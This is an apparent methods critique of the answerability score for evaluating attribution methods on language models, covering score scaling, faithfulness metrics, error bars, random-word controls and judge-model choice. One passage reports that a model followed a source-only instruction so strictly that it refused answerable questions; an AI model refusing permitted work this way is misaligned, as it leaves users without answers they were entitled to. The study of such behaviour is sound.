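$$\text{AS}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[J(h_k(x_n)) = M(x_n)\right]\sum_{w \in h_k(x_n)} a_{n,w} = \text{AR}_k \times \bar{a}_k$$

where *a_{n,w}* is the score of word *w* divided by the total for prompt *n*, and *ā_k* is the average share on the highlighted words among the prompts the judge got right. If the judge is right half the time and the highlights hold 80% of the attribution, the answerability score is 0.40.

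The top-five results support this reading. The highlights and attribution scores are the same under both rules, and only the set of successful prompts grows. The answerability score rises almost exactly in proportion to the rate. Both grow by a factor of 1.23 for occlusion and 1.36 for LIME, and both roughly double for rollout, using the averages of its six models. If the score were an average over the successful prompts alone, it would hardly change. A plain sum over those prompts would also grow with the rate, but it would be in the tens or hundreds.

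This is still an inference from printed averages. Anyone who wants to reuse the measure should check how the repository's answerability script combines and scales the word scores.

Noiser's ratio on Llama-3-8B doesn't fit. Its score of 0.486 and rate of 41% give a ratio of 1.18, or 1.10 under the top-five rule. If shares are non-negative and add up to one, the highlighted words can't hold more than 100% of the total, and rounding the rate to a whole percentage has far too small an effect to explain the excess.

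Negative scores could explain it. Noiser's scores are differences in probability, so a word gets a negative score if adding noise to it makes the answer more likely. In the invented scores for the LeBron James prompt, the highlighted words "LeBron", "James" and "sport" add up to 0.80, but all seven words total 0.79 because "professionally" scores −0.06, so the highlight holds 101% of the total. Another possibility is that the script uses Noiser's raw drops in probability, which don't have to add up to one. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues provide a normalization option for Noiser that may rescale the scores, but it could instead refer to the norms their paper uses to set the amount of noise. Under either explanation, Noiser's 0.97 may not be on the same scale as occlusion's 0.70.

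Even with a common scale, the score has a more basic problem, because a method can raise it without changing what the judge sees. Take a prompt of six words with attribution scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The top half holds 0.80 of the total. Now square every score and divide by the new total:

| Word | Original share | Squared | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.627 |
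| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.157 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |

The top half now holds 0.94. The words are still in the same order, so the judge gets the same three words and gives the same reply, and the answerability rate doesn't change. With a rate of 50% on prompts like this one, the answerability score would rise from 0.40 to 0.47. Taking square roots instead would lower the share to 0.67 and the answerability score to 0.33.

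The same trick could reverse the result of the comparison without revealing anything new about the explained model. Occlusion's rate is 51%, so its score would pass Noiser's 0.438 if its highlights held an average of 86% of the attribution instead of 70%. Raising its attribution scores to a high enough power would probably do this, except where words tie for the top score, because higher powers push almost all of the weight onto the few highest-scoring words.

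The answerability score does not distinguish justified concentration from exaggeration. Failed examples count as zero whether the method put 55% or 99% of its weight on the wrong words, so being more extreme never lowers a method's score. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues could reply that concentration is useful in itself, because a user who sees that "LeBron" has 63% of the weight learns more than one who sees six similar numbers. But a measure that rewarded well-founded confidence would have to penalize confident mistakes. It is more informative to report the rate and the average share *ā_k* in separate columns and rank methods by the rate.

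### Soft-NS and Soft-NC

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also argue for Noiser on the basis of its faithfulness, which they measure on the model being explained. They use normalized soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and normalized soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), which Zhao and Shan (2024) adapted in *ReAGent* from text classifiers to language models that generate text.

Ordinary sufficiency removes every word outside the highlight. Soft sufficiency instead sets part of each token's embedding to zero, and a larger part when the token's score is lower. If token *i* has score *s_i*, each number in its embedding is kept with probability *s_i* and otherwise set to zero, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − *s_i*, so the tokens scored as most important lose the most. Both soft metrics use every token's score, so they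 need no cut-off, and they avoid deleting words outright.

The next step is to compare the explained model's predictions before and after the damage. Zhao and Shan first tried the probability of the answer token. They found that it often fell to almost nothing after any perturbation, because the vocabulary is so large, and different highlights then looked alike. They switched to the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over the whole vocabulary:

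$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{v}\left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

Here *v* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and *p_i* and *p′_i* are the probabilities of token *i* before and after the damage. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability in both.

Write *H_keep* for the distance when important tokens mostly survive, *H_remove* for the distance when they mostly disappear, and *H_0* for the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

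$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Higher is better for both measures, unlike the older definition of sufficiency. Suppose erasing the whole prompt moves the prediction by 0.8, keeping the important tokens moves it by 0.2, and removing them moves it by 0.6. Both measures are then 0.75. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because a partly erased prompt sometimes shifts the prediction further than an empty one.

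Ghasemi Madani and colleagues follow Zhao and Shan in reporting the logarithm of each value divided by the value for random scores. Zero means no better than random. They then add the two logarithms to get one faithfulness score. Noiser had the highest sum on all six models and all three datasets, which is a more consistent result than anything in the answerability tables. The averages of the two components on KNOWN, computed from the figures for each model, show where its lead comes from:

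| Attribution method | Answerability rate | Soft-NS | Soft-NC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Noiser | 45% | 0.31 | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Input-times-gradient | 31% | −0.11 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Last-layer attention | 31% | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | −0.14 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| SHAP (gradient version) | 22% | −0.11 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
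| Integrated gradients | 20% | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 18% | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Attention rollout | 16% | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

More than 80% of Noiser's total comes from Soft-NC. On Soft-NS, Noiser is only slightly ahead of occlusion on average. Occlusion is ahead on five of the six models, though by less than 0.03 on three of them. Noiser is ahead only on Qwen2-0.5B, which is also the only model on which it had the better answerability rate.

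Adding the two components can hide a bad result. For Qwen2-1.5B on LongRA, Noiser has a Soft-NS of −0.96, so random scores preserved the prediction better than Noiser's did. But its Soft-NC is 4.14, which brings the sum to 3.18, still the best of the ten.

The LongRA results also appear to contain a copying error. For eight of the nine baselines, the faithfulness scores and both of their components are identical to four decimal places for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Only SHAP and Noiser have different values for the two models. Two models of different sizes, tested on 209 and 148 prompts, would not produce identical scores by chance. At least one of the columns is probably wrong, which makes the LongRA averages for those eight baselines unreliable. The answerability results use KNOWN and are not affected.

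### Larger scores can look more faithful

Soft-NS and Soft-NC share a weakness with the answerability score, since both depend on how large the attribution scores are. The expected share of the input that survives in a Soft-NS test is simply the average score:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

where *m* is the number of tokens, so methods with larger scores keep more of the prompt.

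Huang and Chan showed the problem in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They computed the original measures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb film reviews. Random scores kept an expected 80 words per review and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Four gradient methods, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, kept about 20 words and had a Soft-NS between 0.086 and 0.089. Random scores did better than every established method in the test. Only Huang and Chan's own method did better than random scores, with a Soft-NS of 0.138 and 62 words kept.

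Their fix is to make every method keep the same expected share. They raise each score to a power α,

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{with } \alpha \text{ such that } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

and then compute the usual measures from the new scores, under the names π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. The six scores from the earlier example have an average of 0.17. To reach a target of π = 0.5, α has to be about 0.35, which turns them into roughly 0.73, 0.57, 0.57, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.35. The order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve, so no single target decides the comparison.

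The correction cancels the effect of squaring, because a method that outputs *s²* instead of *s* gets half the value of α and ends up with identical scores. The correction doesn't fully cancel multiplication by a constant, so the scale of the scores can still matter somewhat.

With the correction, random scores fell from second place to last on Soft-NS for the same IMDb reviews. They were also last on average over five datasets, for both Llama and a Mistral model. On Soft-NC, however, random scores still outranked some methods. They averaged 0.779 on Llama, above last-layer attention (0.768), and matched or beat three of the gradient methods on Mistral. Either those methods are poor at finding the words whose removal matters, or π-Soft-NC is poor at detecting the effect of removing them. Huang and Chan also note that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the input was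 retained.

It is hard to tell how much this bias helped Noiser. If Ghasemi Madani and colleagues had divided every method's scores by their total, all methods would have had the same average score on a given prompt and the bias would have disappeared. They don't report average scores, but the ratio of 1.18 suggests that Noiser's scores were not ordinary shares of a total. However, larger scores should normally raise both Soft-NS and Soft-NC, so score size alone can't easily explain why Noiser did well only on Soft-NC for Qwen2-1.5B on KNOWN and LongRA. Rerunning the ten methods with π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC would be the obvious way to find out.

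### Do the faithful methods have high answerability rates?

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the ten methods on KNOWN, the rank correlation between the summed faithfulness score and the answerability rate is about 0.35. Two methods tie at 31% in the table, and breaking the tie with the unrounded averages lowers the correlation to 0.30. With only ten methods, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

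The rate has a rank correlation of about 0.75 with one component, Soft-NS, and about 0.1 with the other, Soft-NC. This makes sense because Soft-NS and the answerability test both keep the important words and check whether the answer survives, while Soft-NC removes them. For example, Occlusion and LIME have the first and third highest rates and rank second and third on Soft-NS, but they rank below all the gradient methods on Soft-NC.

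I would not rely much on the exact value of 0.75, since it comes from ten averages and several of the methods are closely related. But the pattern suggests that a high answerability rate is at best evidence that the highlighted words are enough for the answer. It is little evidence of whether the explained model would have changed its answer without those words.

### How precise the rates are

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report no error bars or significance tests, although Zhao and Shan did include significance tests with their faithfulness results. For a rate, a rough standard error is easy to calculate. If *p* is the rate and *n* the number of prompts,

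$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 50% on 800 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction. For a rate of 16%, the standard error is 1.3 points.

The difference between two methods is less certain than either rate, with a standard error of about 2.5 points if the two sets of results were independent. By that standard, occlusion's leads of 9 to 12 points over Noiser on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B are far too large to be chance. Its 5-point lead on Gemma-2-2B is borderline. Its 3-point lead on Gemma-2-9B and Noiser's 2-point lead on Qwen2-0.5B could easily be noise.

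But the results are not independent, because both methods score the same prompts and the same judge reads the highlights. The judge will recover some facts from almost any highlight and others from none. These prompts say nothing about which method is better, and the formula for independent samples still counts them as a source of uncertainty. A paired test uses only the prompts on which the two methods have different outcomes. Let *b* be the number that only occlusion gets right and *c* the number that only Noiser gets right. McNemar's test computes

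$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance.

Suppose occlusion leads by 3 points on 800 prompts, so that *b* − *c* is 24. If the methods disagree on 104 prompts, with 64 in favour of occlusion and 40 in favour of Noiser, *z* is 2.4 and the lead is probably real. If they disagree on 300 prompts, with 162 in favour of occlusion and 138 in favour of Noiser, *z* is 1.4 and the lead may not be real. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so a tester needs to save the result for each prompt and publish *b* and *c* along with the rates.

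Averages over the six models require more care because many prompts are counted for several models. The models correctly completed 4,790 prompts in total, but only 1,208 of these are different. Treating all 4,790 as independent tests would make the average look more precise than it is. A bootstrap avoids this by sampling at random from the 1,208 prompts, with replacement, and including all of a prompt's results whenever it is drawn. The spread of the averages over a few thousand such samples gives the standard error.

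These calculations account only for chance in the choice of prompts. LIME, Noiser and the judge also involve randomness, although Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used ten noise draws per prompt to make Noiser's scores more stable. Repeating the whole test with several random seeds would show how much of a small difference comes from this randomness.

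## Separating the highlighted words from what the judge already knows

When a judge replies "basketball" to "LeBron", "James" and "sport", it also uses its own knowledge, because none of the words states which sport LeBron James plays. A rate of 51% therefore depends on both the highlights and what the judge already knows. To find out how much the highlights contributed, the tester has to run the same judge on other inputs.

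A judge can answer correctly even with a poor highlight. Its training may have covered the fact so well that one name is enough, or it may guess a popular sport from the word "plays". It can also repair a broken prompt by inferring the likely missing words from "James" and "sport".

### How often random words would work

Suppose the judge answers "basketball" whenever the highlight contains "sport" and at least one of the two names, and fails otherwise. There are 35 ways to choose three words from the seven in "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". Fifteen of them include "sport", and six of those 15 have no name, which leaves nine. With four words there are again 35 ways, of which 20 include "sport" and four of those have no name, which leaves 16. In general, for *r* words,

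$$P(r) = \frac{\binom{6}{r-1} - \binom{4}{r-1}}{\binom{7}{r}}$$

so chance is 26% with three words and 46% with four. Rounding up instead of down therefore adds 20 points to the chance rate for this prompt.

Chance also depends on how much the judge needs to see:

| The judge succeeds if it sees | Three random words | Four random words |
|---|---|---|
| "sport" and at least one name | 26% | 46% |
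| "LeBron" | 43% | 57% |
| Either name | 71% | 86% |

The ten attribution methods that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared had average rates between 16% and 51%. If chance on the whole of KNOWN were 26%, four would be worse than random, and if it were 46%, only occlusion would be better. One prompt isn't enough to tell which figure is closer, because the prompts differ in length and in how many of their words carry information. Including a row for randomly chosen words in the results would have shown which is closer.

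The row for random highlights would have taken little extra computation. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues already used random scores as the baseline for their faithfulness results. A random highlight depends only on the prompt, so the judge's replies to one random highlight per prompt, 1,208 in all, could be reused for all six explained models. Using several per prompt would reduce the noise. A seven-word prompt has only 35 possible highlights, so the tester could run them all and get the exact rate for random highlights.

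### Other inputs for the same judge

Random words are the most important control. The following table adds six others, using "LeBron", "James" and "sport" as the highlight.

| Control | What the judge receives | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| No words | The instructions and an empty list | How often a blind guess is right |
| Random words | "plays", "the", "James" | How often any three words are enough |
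| Full prompt | All seven words in order | Whether the judge can supply the answer at all |
| Words left out | "professionally", "plays", "the", "of" | Whether the judge needed the highlight |
| Content words only | Three random words, excluding "the" and "of" | How much a method gains by skipping function words |
| Shuffled order | "sport", "LeBron", "James" | How much word order helps |
| Invented or altered facts | A prompt whose answer the judge can't have memorised | How much the judge relies on memory |

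Without the highlighted words, the judge gets the same input for every prompt. Under greedy decoding it should always give the same reply, so it can't be right more often than the most common answer occurs, which makes the control easy to pass. A harder version gives the judge the type of answer, such as a sport or a city, to measure how well it guesses within a category.

A judge's score with the full prompt is an approximate upper limit on its score with only the highlighted words. The judge may fail even with the full prompt because it lacks the relevant fact or gives a different but reasonable word. But the highlighted words can score higher than the full prompt if they leave out a distracting passage.

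Running the judge on the words left out is similar to measuring comprehensiveness, with the judge in place of the explained model. If the judge answers "basketball" from either the highlighted words or the rest of the prompt, the highlight may still be good, because prompts often contain the same information twice. But its success is only weak evidence that the method can choose between words. When the two sets of words differ in size, each needs its own random baseline.

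The control that draws only content words can raise chance a great deal. Without "the" and "of", the example has five words. Five of the ten possible choices of three words contain "sport" and a name, as do four of the five possible choices of four. Chance therefore rises from 26% to 50% for three words and from 46% to 80% for four. A method could comfortably beat ordinary random words just by giving low scores to function words, which requires no information about the explained model.

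Shuffling matters most when the tester lists the words by score, because the judge may pay more attention to whatever comes first. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) found such an effect with whole documents in *MaxShapley*, a method that divides the credit for a search engine's answer among the retrieved sources. On 30 questions with exactly two relevant sources, the overlap between the top-scored sources and the relevant ones was 0.12 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. They therefore shuffled the sources before each model call. In an answerability test, the tester can keep the original order for the main result and report the shuffled rate beside it.

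Invented facts prevent the judge from answering from memory, but the prompt can then contain the answer. In "Everyone in Velm plays korrin. Dara Voss of Velm professionally plays the sport of", any highlight that includes "korrin" reveals the answer. Arithmetic avoids both problems. In "Dara had four apples and bought three, so the number of apples she has is", the answer "seven" is neither in the prompt nor in the judge's memory of Dara. The judge needs both numbers and some sign that it should add them. However, success on arithmetic may not carry over to prompts about facts.

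Altering a fact in the prompt can show whether the judge used the highlighted words or what it already knew. If the prompt adds that LeBron James has switched to tennis, and the explained model answers "tennis", a judge that sees only "LeBron", "James" and "sport" will probably still answer "basketball". It should answer "tennis" only if words about the switch are also highlighted.

### How strong prior knowledge can be

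In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how well judge models predict a text classifier's output with and without explanations. In the condition with the least information, the judge received only the text to classify, a description of the task and the class names, without an explanation or examples of the classifier's behaviour. The classifier had labelled half of the test texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

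On several datasets the judges scored above 0.7, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Presumably the same texts misled both. Agreement with a model's errors is therefore not enough to show that a judge learned something from an explanation.

Explanations added little to what the judge already knew. With one judge, concept and attribution explanations gave statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between settings. In one case, the task was to use biographies to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method's concept for "dentist" included words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another's included "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", but the judge's mean score was 0.712 with both methods.

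The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where judges did worse without explanations and had more room to improve. This suggests testing answerability with obscure facts, or with prompts where the judge usually fails when shown random words. The judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so the size of the effect could differ for larger models. They also read the whole text, whereas an answerability judge sees only part of the prompt. Withholding the rest blocks some shortcuts, but the judge can still recognise a famous name.

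Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, to emphasise behaviour specific to that model. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues instead filtered all of the explained model's mistakes out of KNOWN. Adding them back would make it harder for the judge to succeed by knowing the true answer, but it would also penalise some good highlights. If a small model answers "football" because it misunderstands "LeBron James", a highlight of exactly those words may be faithful, but a well-informed judge will still reply "basketball". A tester should report results on the model's mistakes separately and not treat a low success rate on them as proof of a bad attribution method.

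### A corrected score

The rates for random words and the full prompt give the ordinary rate a scale. Let *R* be the rate with a method's highlights, *R_rand* the rate with equally many random words, and *R_full* the rate with the full prompt. Then

$$R_{\text{corr}} = \frac{R - R_{\text{rand}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{rand}}}$$

is 0 for a method no better than chance and 1 for a method whose highlights work as well as the full prompt. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between annotators in the same way, with perfect agreement in place of *R_full*. The numbers below are invented:

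| | Judge 1: rate | Judge 1: corrected | Judge 2: rate | Judge 2: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 90% | 1.00 | 95% | 1.00 |
| Method A | 60% | 0.50 | 70% | 0.44 |
| Method B | 45% | 0.25 | 62% | 0.27 |
| Random words | 30% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Method C | 24% | −0.10 | 41% | −0.20 |

Method A's raw rate rises ten points when the tester switches to Judge 2, but its corrected score falls because the rate for random words rises even more. Method C scores below chance with both judges, which is not visible from the raw rates alone.

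When the judge, prompts and retained share are the same, the correction never changes the ranking of methods, because it subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every method. It helps with comparisons across judges or retained shares, and it gives zero a meaning: the highlighted words help the judge no more than random words do. The corrected score becomes unreliable when *R_full* and *R_rand* are close. If they are 60% and 50%, an error of two points in *R* changes the corrected score by 0.2. The two rates will be close at high retained shares, where random words include most of the prompt. The tester should publish all three rates along with the corrected score, and compute its uncertainty by resampling prompts for the three rates together.

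Other studies also compare how well a judge does with and without an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human and model judges predict a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it, and the gain is the difference in accuracy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduces a normalised version of this gain, intended to remain informative as models become more capable. Neither measure can replace the random-word control. Almost any words from the prompt will help a judge more than none, so it is more useful to compare a highlight with other words from the same prompt.

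### When the highlight gives the answer away

Sometimes the highlight contains the answer or something very close to it. The judge only has to copy "Toyota" to complete "The Toyota Corolla is a car produced by", or turn "France" into "French" to complete "The official language of France is". Such a highlight may be entirely faithful, because the explained model may have copied the word too. But the judge needs much less information from the rest of the highlight to succeed on these prompts.

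Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with leakage in explanations written as sentences. They trained a judge to predict a model's output from the input, the explanation or both. An explanation leaks if the judge gets the output right from the explanation alone. Write *x* for the input, *e* for the explanation and *ŷ* for the model's output, and let a bracket be 1 when the judge predicts *ŷ* correctly from what follows the bar. For the *n₀* examples that don't leak and the *n₁* that do,

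$$\text{LAS}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in \text{group } g}\Big([\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, e_i] - [\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Each group has equal weight, however few examples it contains.

Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 explanations leak. Adding the explanations raises the judge's correct predictions from 81 to 90 in that group and lowers them from 6 to 3 among the other ten. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 93%, but LAS is −10 because it averages the changes in the two groups, +10 and −30 points, with equal weight.

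Hase and colleagues found differences of this kind. On a dataset of commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the judge predict 92.3% of its outputs, compared with 90.1% for human explanations of human answers. The model's explanations were slightly better on accuracy, but their LAS score was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

The leakage test is awkward for answerability because it checks whether a judge can get the answer from the explanation alone, which is what the answerability rate counts. In their terms, the rate measures how often highlights leak. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since they estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak on the commonsense questions and 97% on e-SNLI. But they control for leakage, while answerability uses it as the result.

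A tester can't simply compute LAS for highlights, because a highlight repeats words from the input. If the judge already has the full prompt, the highlight adds only which words were selected. A simpler check is to separate the prompts that contain the answer, or a word with the same stem, from those that don't. If a method's lead comes entirely from prompts that do, such as the Toyota one, the method may only be good at finding words to copy.

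One of their findings supports using answerability as a measure of plausibility, because it is some evidence that people find explanations more convincing when the answer is easy to recover from them. They collected 902 crowd ratings of explanations on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the judge could get the answer from the explanation alone, while LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. Explanations that revealed the answer scored only modestly higher than the others, averaging 2.58 against 2.44 on the commonsense questions and 3.21 against 3.02 on the sentence pairs, and nobody in this experiment rated highlighted words.

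Attempts to remove prior knowledge can make leakage worse. Poché and colleagues studied an earlier safeguard that replaces class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the judge has to work out what each label means. They added a baseline explanation method that gives only the original name of each class. When the classifier predicts "Class_0", for example, the explanation is "surgeon". This baseline beat every other concept method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. For prompts with invented facts, the equivalent baseline highlights the answer wherever it occurs and fills the remaining places with random words. If it beats the real attribution methods, the test is rewarding highlights that let the judge copy the answer.

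### Choosing the judge

A stronger judge can make the answerability test less informative. If it can answer from either name in the LeBron James prompt, four random words are enough 86% of the time, and no method can do much better. Treviso and Martins chose a simple judge for a similar reason. But a weak judge may fail even on the full prompt. Poché and colleagues recommend better models, although their judges had a different task. Three of their four judges gave similar results, while Llama-3.1-8B reversed the pattern, possibly because it was less capable. A reasonable compromise is to try several models on a separate set of prompts and choose the one with the largest gap between its scores on the full prompt and on random words.

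The judge is a Llama model, so it might also have an advantage when the explained model is from the same family. Averaged over the ten methods, the rates were about 32% for both explained Llama models and 27% to 32% for the other four, so there is no clear sign of an advantage.

The filter on KNOWN also leaves little room for a family advantage, since without wrong answers the judge can't benefit from repeating a mistake typical of its family. A family relationship could still affect which prompts remain, since two related models may know the same facts. It would matter much more if the test included wrong answers, because models trained on similar data may make similar errors. Hase and colleagues found a broader version of this effect, in which models were better than humans at predicting models and humans were better at predicting humans, with an average difference of about 13 percentage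 points.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that models benefit from privileged knowledge of themselves when explaining their own behaviour. The finding concerns written explanations, but it is a reason for caution in using the explained model as its own judge. At least one judge should come from an unrelated model family.

The wording of the instructions can also matter. The published answerability prompt doesn't mention another model. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) explicitly tells its predictor to anticipate how another AI would answer and not give its own view. This distinction makes no difference on the filtered KNOWN prompts, but it matters once the test includes wrong answers. Even then, the explicit instruction may not help much. When Poché and colleagues told their judges to simulate the classifier and changed nothing else, agreement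 with the classifier generally fell.

Patel and colleagues give an example of how sensitive judges can be to small changes in text. They asked a model to grade two answers with the same meaning, one of which stated that Connie May Fowler was "definitely" a memoirist. The model gave that answer 0.3 out of 1 and the version without "definitely" 1.0. Each grade was the same in all ten runs, so repeating the test with identical wording would not have revealed the problem. An answerability tester should try a few paraphrases of the instructions and report the range of results.

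Using several judges helps only if the tester publishes their results separately. The three judges with similar results in Poché and colleagues' study agreed on about 85% of their predictions, so a majority vote would mostly have matched each judge's own predictions. Separate results would show whether occlusion beats Noiser with every judge, which would make the finding fairly robust, or whether the order changes from judge to judge, which an average would hide.

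### Telling the judge to use only the words it sees

One possible solution is to forbid the judge from using its own knowledge. Patel and colleagues designed prompts to make their model rely solely on the supplied sources. In one of the methods they compare, a model answers the query from a subset *I* of the sources and a judge grades the answer. They then subtract the grade for an answer written without any sources:

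$$U(I) = \tilde{U}(I) - \tilde{U}(\emptyset)$$

This subtraction is useful because it doesn't depend on the model obeying the instruction. If the model can answer from memory, the second term will be high and the sources will get less credit. The query remains when the sources are removed, so the model can still use what it knows. The no-words control in an answerability test is weaker because the judge can't tell from an empty list that the prompt was about LeBron James, so it doesn't use what it knows about him.

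Models can also be too obedient. Patel and colleagues told models not to fill gaps in the sources from their own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 followed this instruction so strictly that it refused to answer even when the sources contained enough information, and the researchers left it out of their main experiments.

A tester can check both kinds of failure with altered facts. Suppose a source states that LeBron James now plays tennis professionally, and the question is which sport he plays. If the judge answers "basketball" instead of "tennis", it is using its memory rather than the source. The tester should also include some questions that the sources answer fully and some that they don't answer, to check that the judge refuses only the second kind. Asking the judge whether it used outside knowledge can't replace these tests, because its reply may be wrong.

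For KNOWN, the instruction makes little sense because the words "LeBron", "James" and "sport" don't contain the answer, so a judge that followed it would have to refuse. The test needs the judge to supply the missing fact. It is better to allow this and measure the effect with random words than to forbid it and rely on the judge to disobey by the right amount.

### Testing whether the judge relies on a shortcut

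The controls show that a shortcut exists, but the judge may not be using it. Even if random words succeed on 46% of prompts, the judge might still read a good highlight carefully. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examine whether judges use an available shortcut in a related field, where judges read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. They propose four tests, each with a counterpart in answerability.

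The first restricts the input. On 311 runs of a text-game agent, a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. A rule that picked the last step with any written reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning said, was right in 310 runs. For answerability, the equivalent is a rule that builds highlights without using the explained model, such as keeping all names and then the last noun. On the LeBron James prompt, this gives "LeBron", "James" and "sport", a perfect highlight. An attribution method should beat such a rule across the whole dataset.

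The second test moves the cue and leaves the error where it is. Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, so that the reasoning no longer stopped there. The two untrained judges tested this way lost at most nine points of accuracy. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points. They rarely switched their answer to the new last step, so a tester who counted only those switches, without also measuring the fall in accuracy, would have missed their dependence on the cue.

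Someone testing answerability could write the names in lower case to see whether the judge relies on capital letters, or replace "LeBron James" with "Serena Williams" and check that the judge's reply changes to "tennis". Xu and Gao's results are also a reason to use an untrained judge, as Ghasemi Madani and colleagues did. A judge trained on pairs of highlights and answers could learn patterns unrelated to the meaning of the words.

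The third test, residual accuracy, covers only the cases that the simple rule gets wrong. In an invented example, the judge succeeds with random words on 300 of 800 prompts and with a method's highlights on 440. If 200 of the 440 are among the 500 prompts where the judge failed with random words, the residual rate is 40%. The judge also fails with the highlights on 60 prompts where it succeeded with random words. Xu and Gao recommend reporting such losses because the residual rate doesn't count them. Here the gains are 25% of all prompts and the losses are 7.5%, so the method leads by 17.5 percentage points overall.

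The last test is whether a ranking depends on the mix of cases. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw one turn at a time both got 82 of 163 failures right. The classifier was 17.6 points better on errors the benchmark's developers had inserted and 34.5 points worse on natural ones. These differences cancelled out only because about two thirds of the errors were inserted. KNOWN also mixes different kinds of facts, and a method that does well on sports may do badly on languages or places. Publishing the rates for each type of answer, with a random-word rate for each, would show whether a method's lead depends on how many prompts of each type the dataset contains.

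## Whether a recovered answer shows what the explained model used

If the judge recovers far more answers from a method's highlights than from random control words, the highlights contain enough information for the judge to recover those answers. This doesn't show that the explained model used the highlighted words, because the judge is a different model and may reach "basketball" in a different way.

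### Two readers and four outcomes

To compare the judge with the explained model, the tester gives each highlight to both. This adds a second check, *M*(*h*) = *M*(*x*), to the usual *J*(*h*) = *M*(*x*), so each prompt has one of four outcomes.

Two invented models show how the outcomes arise. Model A recognises LeBron James. Model B has learned a shortcut and answers "basketball" whenever a prompt contains "professionally plays", because that phrase mostly appeared next to basketball players in its training text. Both complete the LeBron James prompt correctly, so the filter on KNOWN would keep the prompt for both.

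| Explained model | Highlight | Judge's reply | Explained model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "LeBron", "James", "sport" | basketball | basketball |
| B | "LeBron", "James", "sport" | basketball | football |
| B | "professionally", "plays", "the" | piano | basketball |
| A | "plays", "the", "of" | Shakespeare | piano |

With Model A and the player's name, both readers recover the answer. This is the best outcome, but it doesn't prove that Model A used the name. If the prompt also mentioned the NBA, Model A might normally rely on "NBA" and use the name only when "NBA" is missing. Removing the name from the full prompt would reveal this, because the answer wouldn't change.

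The same highlight is wrong for Model B, which never used the name, but the answerability test counts it as a success. A user who sees the highlight will conclude that Model B answered from information about LeBron James. The user may then trust the model to complete "Serena Williams professionally plays the sport of" correctly, but it will again answer "basketball".

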